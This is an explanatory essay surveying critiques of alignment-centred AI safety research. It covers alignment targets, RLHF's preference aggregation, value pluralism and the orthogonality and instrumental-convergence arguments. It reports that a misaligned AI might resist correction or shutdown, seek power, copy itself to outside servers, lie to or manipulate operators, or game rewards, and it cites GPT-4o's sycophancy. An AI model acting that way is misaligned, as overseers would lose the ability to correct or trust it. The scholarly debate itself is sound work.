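# Critiques of alignment-centred AI safety research: its philosophical assumptions, the risks it underweights, and human adaptation

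## What alignment-centred safety research claims

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour and aims match a chosen target, such as its developers' intentions or human values. It is one branch of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and the technology's wider social effects. Many safety researchers regard it as the branch on which the rest depend. Some go further and hold the alignment-first view that nobody should build or deploy much more capable AI until the alignment problem is solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds this view and wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

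Most criticisms of alignment-centred safety research attack a particular definition of alignment or a particular step in the argument for prioritising it, so both need to be stated carefully.

### Aligned with what?

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to order the week's groceries and spend as little as possible. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six targets the assistant might aim at, and what it ordered would depend on the target.

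An assistant aligned with her *instructions* does exactly what she said, so if she asks for the cheapest week's groceries, it may well buy a sack of rice. Gabriel's example of this literalism is CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which an AI agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. An assistant aligned with her *intentions* understands that she meant ordinary meals at a sensible price. This takes a good deal of background knowledge about language and custom, and it gives no protection when the intention is foolish or malicious.

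*Revealed preferences* are the ones her behaviour shows. Her past orders include a lot of beer, so the assistant adds beer to her order. Gabriel's technical objection is that many different sets of preferences would explain the same shopping history. He also objects on moral grounds that people choose things that harm them, some people want to see others harmed, and people who have had little often learn to want little. *Informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. She might drop the cheap yoghurt on learning how much sugar it contains, but still want the beer however much she knew about it. An assistant that served her *interests* would aim at what is objectively good for her, so it would leave the beer out even then.

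Finally, an assistant aligned with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. It considers other people and animals as well as the shopper, so it takes into account conditions on the egg farm and whether she is about to take the shop's last tin of infant formula during a shortage. Gabriel favours values, specifically principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and thinks people can look for such principles without agreeing on which moral theory is true.

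Researchers use "alignment" for targets at both ends of this range. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave the narrow definition, which he called intent alignment, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Because this definition concerns motive, an assistant that tries to buy what the shopper wants but picks the wrong coffee is aligned but mistaken. If it knows what she wants and orders something else for ends of its own, it is misaligned, however competent it is. The broad definition, value alignment, requires a system to act in accordance with human values. A system that faithfully helps a poisoner could be fully intent-aligned but badly misaligned under the broad definition.

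The difference between value alignment and intent alignment matters because many criticisms apply to only one of them. Humanity's lack of a single set of values is a serious objection to value alignment. It is a weaker objection to intent alignment, which needs an account of what one operator wants, though that is also hard. The danger of an obedient machine in the wrong hands is an objection to intent alignment as a complete safety programme, but Christiano never presented it as one.

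Alignment-centred research also assumes that engineers can first solve the technical problem of getting values into a machine, then load whichever values we like. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, has a structure much like that of utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the greatest total happiness. Rights are harder to fit into this structure, because a right forbids certain acts however large the gain. If this is right, choosing a training method already favours some values over others.

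### The argument in five premises

The case for putting alignment first comes in many versions. Most of them rest on these five premises.

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities by a wide margin.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. Many different goals give a capable agent reason to gain power.
4. Training does not reliably instil the goal that developers intend.
5. A failure could be irreversible.

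MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's 2025 statement of its full case, supports premise 1 by arguing that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can multiply an AI system's hardware far more easily than evolution could widen the human birth canal to fit a larger brain. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a weaker assumption about capability. It requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion,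 and that can plan with an accurate sense of what power would do for them.

Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so an agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi need not be stupid. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks the thesis would hold even if we discovered moral facts that motivate every fully rational being, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps such facts. As Bostrom points out, the thesis concerns only what is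 logically possible, so we cannot infer from it which goals the machines we build are likely to have.

Premise 3 is instrumental convergence. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) had argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show tendencies such as self-improvement unless designers counteracted them. Bostrom's version is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable, getting better technology and acquiring resources. The pi-calculator would have reason to seek power even though power is not its goal, because more computers would let it calculate more digits and people might otherwise switch it off. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition if acquiring resources had no downside for the agent, since it could always use more of them to check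 again that there are 32. Bostrom hedges this premise too, noting that an agent that has no easy way to expand, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not benefit from acquiring more.

Premise 4 turns these possibilities into a forecast, but its defenders interpret it differently. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, so a highly competent machine will pursue an objective with something missing. MIRI calls this the problem of outer alignment and worries more about inner alignment, the problem of getting any particular goal into a system at all, which it thinks we are nowhere near solving. A training algorithm adjusts a modern neural network until its behaviour scores well, but a network can score well for many different reasons. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured reproductive success and produced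 creatures fond of sugar and fat. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Evidence that models have become good at understanding what people mean would count heavily against Russell's version of the premise but barely weaken MIRI's.

Premise 5 is that developers may not get the chance to learn from failures, as engineers normally do. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, with a power-seeking system, which would also actively resist being removed. By premise 3, an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist both correction and shutdown, because either would make it less likely to achieve that goal. MIRI adds that many of the relevant problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers must solve them on "the first critical try". Carlsmith is more careful and separates the initial damage from its eventual outcome.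 One step of his argument requires only that power-seeking systems do a great deal of damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth. Another is that this damage grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and people might notice and respond before it does.

The list of five omits two assumptions. One is that someone will build and deploy such systems, which Carlsmith makes an explicit premise and supports by pointing to strong incentives. The other is that advanced systems will pursue goals at all, and do so as persistently as a chess program pursues checkmate. MIRI argues that they will because solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-directed behaviour, but this claim is one of the most contested in the debate.

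People who accept all five premises draw different conclusions from them. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon and forcefully. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that does not explain such a large gap. An objection may therefore refute the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain and still leave a one-in-ten risk, which most people would think worth a great deal of effort to reduce. The risk alone also does not establish the alignment-first view. Carlsmith explicitly leaves aside which interventions would reduce the danger and how they compare with other work.

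### From Wiener to the laboratories

The worry predates the field. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had seen learning programs beat their own programmers at checkers after ten or twenty hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was as troubled by machines' speed as by their purpose. He warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its users had better be certain that the purpose they have given it is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Wiener thus outlined both premises 4 and 5, neither of which requires a machine cleverer than its owner.

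MIRI was founded in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It changed course within about three years, when its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would not share human values by default. Omohundro and Bostrom then developed a general theory of the problem, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience. Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, restated the problem as a mistake in the foundations of the field, where designers give machines fixed objectives. He proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from what people do. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people switching it off.

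The AI laboratories took a more practical road, and its main vehicle is preference learning: training a model on people's choices between outputs. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The developers then use reinforcement learning to push the original model towards answers that score highly. The attraction is that people can often recognise what they cannot define. Researchers taught a robot to do backflips by showing people short clips of its attempts and asking which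 looked best, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounted in 2022 in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes two variants: direct preference optimization, which learns directly from the comparisons, and Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to generate the feedback.

In Gabriel's terms, RLHF comes closest to alignment with preferences, specifically those of the people who did the rating. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that practice relies heavily on preferences, even though researchers increasingly agree that the preferences people reveal are not enough for value alignment. MIRI has a different objection, based on premise 4, that this kind of training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves open what goal, if any, lies underneath.

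### Three charges

One charge against the programme is that it relies on doubtful claims about values, minds and agents. In the column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell rejects the picture behind premise 2, arguing that human intelligence is closely tied to our goals and social surroundings. Mitchell sees nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that anyone could build the intelligence first and insert the goals afterwards. A second charge is that the programme underweights risks that well-behaved systems would still create. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective once they interact with one another and with human institutions. The third charge is that alignment researchers neglect adaptation by treating society as fixed, when people, organisations and laws constantly change in response to AI, for better and for worse.

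No single group of critics makes all three charges. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, but also sharp criticism from researchers who work on the dangers of AI and thought it gave too little attention to harms already under way. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces how disputes like this one fed a story of two camps, "ethics" against "alignment", and rejects the story because each supposed camp disagrees internally and many people belong to neither. Russell defends the alignment programme, but in the same essay he warns that machines may mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and that people may grow feeble as machines take over the running of civilisation. The charges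 are also logically independent. If Mitchell is right about intelligence and goals, that casts doubt on premise 2 and the paperclip machine, but it doesn't change how likely Großmann's harmful collective of well-behaved systems is.

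## The objection that human values are not a usable target

To align a machine with human values, developers need a stand-in for those values that a training algorithm can use. They nearly always use people's preferences, condensed into a numerical score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the outlook behind this practice "preferentist" and argue that it confuses evidence about what people value with the values themselves. If they are right, collecting more and better preference data will not fix the problem, because preferences are the wrong target.

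### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute four theses to the field. They see these as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and think most alignment methods assume at least two of them.

One thesis about human behavior is that people act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences, and that a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, can represent those preferences. Researchers who use this model allow for mistakes. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option.

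This model treats errors as random noise, but people err in systematic ways. For example, they mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and the wording of a question affects their answers. A machine cannot learn both people's errors and their preferences from behaviour alone, because someone who pursues her goals well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd second reading, and suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, which makes some errors much more likely than others.

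Critics also object to representing values with a utility function, which gives each option a single number. Suppose a woman must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. Nor are they equally good, because then adding a hundred pounds to one option would make it the better choice, and it doesn't. A utility function can't represent this, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Even where she does have a preference, it shows only that one option ranks above another. People form preferences from richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, and a machine that learns the ranking without the reasons has little basis for judging new cases.

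Another thesis is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems on that basis. Decision theorists defend this partly with the "money pump" argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up with what she started with and less money. This counts against circular preferences, but it doesn't obviously count against gaps in preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. They add that expected utility theory gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having. If rationality permits gaps, a faithful assistant has no duty to close them. An assistant that had privately scored both countries would have a reason to nudge the woman towards one of them.

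According to the third thesis, aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying her preferences. But her preferences change as she gets older, reflects on them or adjusts to what is available, and perhaps as she uses AI itself. Gabriel's appeal to informed preferences covers changes that come from learning facts, but not the case of someone who takes up opera in order to become a person who enjoys it, since neither her earlier nor her later self is better informed. The data developers collect also doesn't match the thesis. A rater who says that an answer follows the instructions well is judging how good it is of its kind, and she may have no wish to read it. A score built from such judgements is a decent guide within one task but a poor one across a person's life. A system that maximised it over a long relationship could raise its score by persuading her to make requests that are easier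 to satisfy.

In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that users can rate a model highly even when it doesn't serve their interests. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how positive user feedback made an update to the company's GPT-4o model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it, although many users still rated it highly.

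The last thesis extends the idea to many people: the system should maximise their aggregate preferences. It has a theorem behind it, by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

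U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's assumptions, for the reasons above, and that anyone can compare utilities between people without a further moral argument. They also give cases where adding up people's answers gives the wrong result even if the theorem holds. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but that does not settle whether the model should do it. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their average judgement of harm will miss those tropes too.

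### A circle of majorities

Averaging also loses information. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare three answers to a medical question. Answer A is blunt, B is reassuring, and C only advises seeing a doctor.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer answer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. When a developer pools these choices, they form a cycle in which each answer beats the next by two to one, even though every rater is individually consistent.

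RLHF usually turns reward scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model. This is Boltzmann's formula applied to two options with β set to 1, so its prediction depends only on the gap between the scores r(A) and r(B). To predict the observed two-thirds, r(A) must exceed r(B) by ln 2, or about 0.69. Likewise, r(B) must exceed r(C) by 0.69, and r(C) must exceed r(A) by 0.69. No scores can meet all three conditions, because the three differences must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08.

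Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, then finds the scores that reproduce each answer's total number of wins. A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B and one-third of those with C, so if each round compares every pair once, A averages one win per round, as do B and C. Equal scores also predict one win per round, half from each of an answer's two comparisons. The model therefore gives all three answers the same score, however many comparisons raters make, and predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pair, whereas one answer in each pair actually wins 67 per cent of the time.

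A tie may still be a reasonable verdict, since the three answers have equal claims and majority rule cannot choose between them either. But the model would give the same scores if every rater were indifferent, or if raters were evenly split on every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores could not tell these situations apart.

The distortion is worse in some cases that contain no circle. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of its rivals. But everybody prefers B to C, so B wins an average of 1.4 contests per round against A's 1.2, and the model gives B the higher score. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, gives the same result, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF with pooled raters is equivalent to it. Developers who use the statistical model therefore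 adopt this voting rule, whether or not they would have chosen it.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep the preference data but treat it as evidence of the norms that suit an AI system's social role, which they think the system should follow. For a self-driving car, these are largely the rules of the road. For a general-purpose assistant, they are the standards of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices like the emigrant's to the user, respects her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and declines to help her hurt others. They think the people a system affects should negotiate its norms, and the result need not follow the majority. For instance, copyright holders might get a veto over the story-writing model no matter how many users want it.

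Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning is adequate for bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They also think RLHF already teaches role norms, since raters judge answers by standards such as truthfulness, and that its developers merely describe it badly. For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, much of their critique is therefore about how developers describe the training, but it has more force against an assistant that manages someone's affairs for years.

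The proposal also does not end disagreement about values, because people disagree about roles too. For example, they may disagree about whether a good assistant should help a terminally ill user find out about assisted dying. Where people do not actually agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fall back on the norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and somebody has to work out what those are. Their best defence is that agreeing on some norms is far easier than agreeing on a scale that ranks every outcome. That seems right, since people with opposed religions obey the same traffic laws.

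### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, which first appeared in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) makes a broader argument that would also count against written norms. He argues that optimising a system towards a formal statement of values, whether a reward function or a written constitution, cannot by itself produce robust alignment, meaning alignment that survives greater capability, unfamiliar situations and more autonomy. This is narrower than Großmann's claim that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient, but it is still a claim of impossibility. He gives three arguments for it.

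One argument for this objection comes from David Hume, who observed that purely factual premises cannot entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Preference data are purely factual. They record, for example, that a rater clicked on answer A. The click may express a moral conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. Spizzirri holds that no amount of data can resolve this, because what people chose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose.

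This argument conflates two problems. Whether the rater acted on a whim is a question of fact, which a developer can investigate by asking her or by checking whether she makes the same choice next week. The logical gap is real, but it is an obstacle only to deriving norms from data alone. Developers can supply a norm and use data to work out what it requires. Spizzirri anticipates this reply and answers that the norm they usually supply, that people have a utility function and the system should serve it, is false because values are plural. But developers can choose other norms, such as "Follow the user's instructions within the law", which doesn't presuppose that anyone has a utility function. Hume's point therefore shows that somebody must choose a norm and defend it, which Gabriel already accepts, and the claim of impossibility needs a different argument.

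Spizzirri draws mainly on the value pluralism of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If so, no utility function can represent them completely. An engineer might respond by keeping the values separate and discarding only options that do worse on some values and better on none. Spizzirri replies that the system must eventually pick one of the remaining options, and that to do so it must apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time.

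Spizzirri is right that a single score cannot represent incommensurable values, but it does not follow that a system that acts must be misaligned. Choosing an option does not commit the chooser to a scale on which that option ranks highest. A judge who must choose between mercy and equal treatment sacrifices something either way, and we do not conclude that she lacks the right values. If the argument worked, it would also apply to every human being and to Spizzirri's preferred alternative, an AI system that develops its values through interaction, as children do, because that system would have to act too.

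His remaining argument is that any fixed statement of values will not fit the world the AI system helps create. Suppose developers train a model to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the model becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean explaining clearly or explaining faithfully, and the original training never separated the two. Retraining on people's ratings will not help if the raters cannot tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one.

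This is a serious practical difficulty, but developers can revise their statements of values. Spizzirri answers that revision only turns "a static trap into a moving trap". Legislators similarly keep rewriting laws, usually late, for technologies their predecessors did not foresee, and yet the law often works well enough. Philosophy can't settle how much harm a late revision would allow, because that is a question of fact. The essay that recounts the GPT-4o episode makes a similar observation but draws a milder conclusion, comparing alignment to a marriage, which people have to keep working at rather than solve.

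Spizzirri believes that the arguments are stronger together because solving each problem requires first solving another. Learning values from data requires data that converge, weighing plural values requires grounds for the weights, and both require concepts that keep their meaning. This circularity is a problem only for someone who wants a complete specification of human values. A partial one, such as "don't deceive your operators and stop when they tell you to", does not depend on ranking liberty against equality. Spizzirri concedes that "partial and iterative specification of processes and constraints" may work in practice, and that verifying values an AI system had developed for itself would be at least as hard as verifying specified ones.

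### What alignment papers assume

These objections would matter less if few researchers held the views they criticise. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common those views are. Starting from four heavily cited papers, they collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They worked down this list from the most cited and kept 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about how it treats values.

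| What the annotators found | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Names no specific group whose values should count | 91% | 80% |
| Describes values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% |
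| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

Only 9 per cent of the papers based values on principles, and only 3 per cent described values "thickly", as part of the life of a particular society. Of the 94, 29 reported how many people had done the rating. Most of those pools of raters had fewer than 100 members, though one had 13,000. Some researchers had replaced human raters with language models because people are slow, expensive or inconsistent. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans" and fear that it will make a narrow idea of value harder to contest.

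The sample explains much of the result. All four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or training helpful and harmless assistants, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences. RLHF maximises a learned reward by design, and Smart and colleagues themselves call the 87 per cent unsurprising. Starting from papers on interpretability, or from the philosophical literature, might have produced quite different results. The review also stops at 2024.

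Some of the figures are also unreliable. The annotators agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as static or dynamic, thin or thick, and single or plural, so those results deserve little weight. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the 15 rows of their table average 70 per cent. They also report that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not give the size of the rater pool, while 29 papers did. If those 29 were the other 23 per cent, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, but there were only 94 in all.

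Researchers can also train models by optimising preferences without believing that human values are individual, static and reducible to utility, although Smart and colleagues argue that the method commits them to this view. Similarly, an engineer can design a wing to minimise drag without thinking that low drag is the purpose of flying. In one of the four starting papers, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI state that their method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The review does establish that preference-learning researchers seldom explain what they mean by values, even when they claim to be aligning models with them.

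### Doing without a theory of value

Some researchers would say that they leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper on whether weak supervisors can train stronger models, in which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI write, "No need to solve human values." Burns and colleagues assume that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophe without first settling what human values are or how to combine them.

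This is the intent-alignment reply, and it is a good one for its limited purpose. Berlin's pluralism holds that values such as liberty and equality share no common measure. Even if that is true, it does not undermine work on preventing a system from copying itself to an outside server or lying to its operators.

*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the reply further and argues that people could delegate ethics as well. The head of an AI company might tell an intent-aligned superintelligence to "maximize ethical goodness". If asked, he would say that goodness might include things he hasn't thought of, but not special favours for his friends. A system that did what he meant would adopt this openness to correction, so nobody would need to finish moral philosophy first. The post acknowledges that the plan fails if the user is selfish, or if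 cruder AI has already warped people's judgement. Its deliberately silly example is an advertising campaign so persuasive that whoever gives the command asks for a universe filled with Coca-Cola.

A further weakness is that a user's intentions don't cover every question. The emigrant has no settled intention about how much freedom a given income is worth, and the head of the company has probably never formed one about how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now. The system then has to extend the user's intentions, and there may be several ways to do so, each of which she would accept if it were the only one she heard.

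Intent alignment also leaves open whose intent should count when many people share a system. Gabriel and his co-author Geoff Keeling propose settling this through a fair process. They treat the search for the shared principles that Gabriel favours as a political problem, in work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite as close to their own. Their approach answers Hume's point because it states its moral premise openly, and Berlin's because it needs no common scale of value. It could also help the three groups of raters, even though no answer is the majority's favourite. Each group could have an assistant that answers in the style it likes, or, if they must share one, a lottery could choose its style.

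But fairness is itself a value, and people understand it differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two versions. In one, an agreement is fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. The other is more demanding and requires the agreement to rest on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The two could lead to very different outcomes for people who have little to bargain with. So a fair process replaces a disagreement about everything people value with a smaller but still unsettled disagreement about fairness.

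### Too little philosophy

Other critics complain that the field neglects philosophy altogether, rather than that it relies on dubious philosophy. The most persistent is Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he asks why "virtually nobody else" works on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, or on making AI systems philosophically competent. Similarly, a reader who commented on the essay that compares alignment to marriage thought it 70 per cent likely that the safety-minded AI companies are wrong to treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem.

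In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that this neglect is dangerous. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they understand remains open, but they may well deploy one with problems they cannot see. Solving the obvious problems may therefore fail to reduce existential risk, or even increase it, because it brings deployment closer while the obscure problems remain unsolved. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai lists many such obscure problems, including that power may corrupt people's values or reveal how bad they already were, and notes that many of them are philosophical. His argument depends on leaders holding back a system until the visible problems are solved. If they would deploy it anyway, solving those problems reduces risk without bringing deployment closer.

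Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), examine a philosophical problem that they think alignment researchers have neglected. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for reproductive success, and that this gives us reason to doubt they are true. If so, a system faithfully aligned with human values might copy our mistakes. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, which in moral philosophy usually means weighting rival moral views by how plausible they are.

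*Can AI do philosophy?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect advanced AI to be good at philosophy. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so progress could be quick. Superintelligent systems could also devise ways to make AI better at it, and a machine could presumably imitate whatever enables humans to do philosophy. Dai is less confident. In June 2026 he discussed with Forethought, in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, whether the wisdom of frontier systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

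Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of the complaint. In an essay from his series on how to solve the alignment problem, he describes philosophy as how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, which advanced AI systems will have to do constantly. There may be no objectively correct way to decide, for example, whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong, but we would still want an AI to reason about the question in a way we could endorse. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do this. He is more worried about whether they will be disposed to, and about how anyone could check, since ethical conclusions, unlike forecasts, can't eventually be compared with what happened.

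But he doesn't think we must solve philosophy first. We would have to if we were building a machine to rule the universe, because its values would have to be exactly right under unlimited optimisation. He thinks we should build systems that follow instructions and do not go rogue, and their concepts need only hold up under the pressure those systems put on them. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters. Killing people, escaping onto outside servers and lying about one's motives are easy to classify as unacceptable. Many other philosophical mistakes are survivable, and human societies make them all the time. Developers could therefore build safe systems first, then use them to help with the harder questions.

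Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Every persuasive argument changes someone's mind, so we need a fairly subtle account of respect for other people's reasoning to say which ways of changing minds are legitimate. A superintelligent system would have methods of influence we could not follow, so we could not check its judgement case by case. Developers cannot leave this question for later, because the systems that help them with alignment research will already be able to manipulate them. The intent-alignment reply faces the same problem. A system that can shape what its user wants can satisfy her intentions perfectly, and whether it has served or used her then depends on the concept of manipulation it was following.

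## The objection that the takeover argument rests on weak assumptions about minds and agents

People need to solve alignment before building a very capable system only if a misaligned one would be dangerous, not merely unhelpful. The five premises are meant to show that it would be dangerous, because a very capable system with the wrong goal would try to take power from people and might well succeed. Several philosophers have examined this argument premise by premise. Most of their objections make a premise less probable or show that its defenders have not yet given good reasons for it, and few show that a premise is false.

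### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the takeover argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, but at a higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion does not follow.

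Müller and Cannon consider whether one meaning of intelligence could serve for both claims, starting with instrumental intelligence. Programs that play chess or Go far better than any human already have plenty of it, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. A dangerous Go program would have to reason beyond the game and work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. They argue that a program that can reason broadly enough to plan the bank robbery should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, since they see no principled point at which its reasoning would stop. If we use general intelligence for both claims instead, the claim about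 goals looks doubtful, since people have general intelligence and do sometimes reconsider their goals and act on the result.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can think about anything, including the proposition that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. The proposition is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" and true if it means "causes suffering" or "breaks the Ten Commandments". A superintelligent program would know this, but its only goal would still be to win at Go. It would also judge any new goal by its current one. A machine that maximises paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always worse. Häggström's exception is a case where a stronger AI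 promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine switches goals and to smash the heap if the machine refuses. On this account, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

The reply assumes that the machine has a final goal that no reasoning could change, and Häggström admits that this is partly circular. The machine would reform if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Müller and Cannon rely instead on the fact that people revise their goals. Häggström suspects that people do so because they have no clear view of their final goals. That may be right, but a neural network whose goals emerged from training could be just as unclear about them.

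*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, makes a different argument against goal preservation. It argues that an agent that drops its goal is not failing to take the means to that goal, because it no longer has it. This seems right about an agent whose goal simply lapses, but it is less convincing about one that must decide today whether to accept retraining tomorrow, because that agent still has the old goal when it decides.

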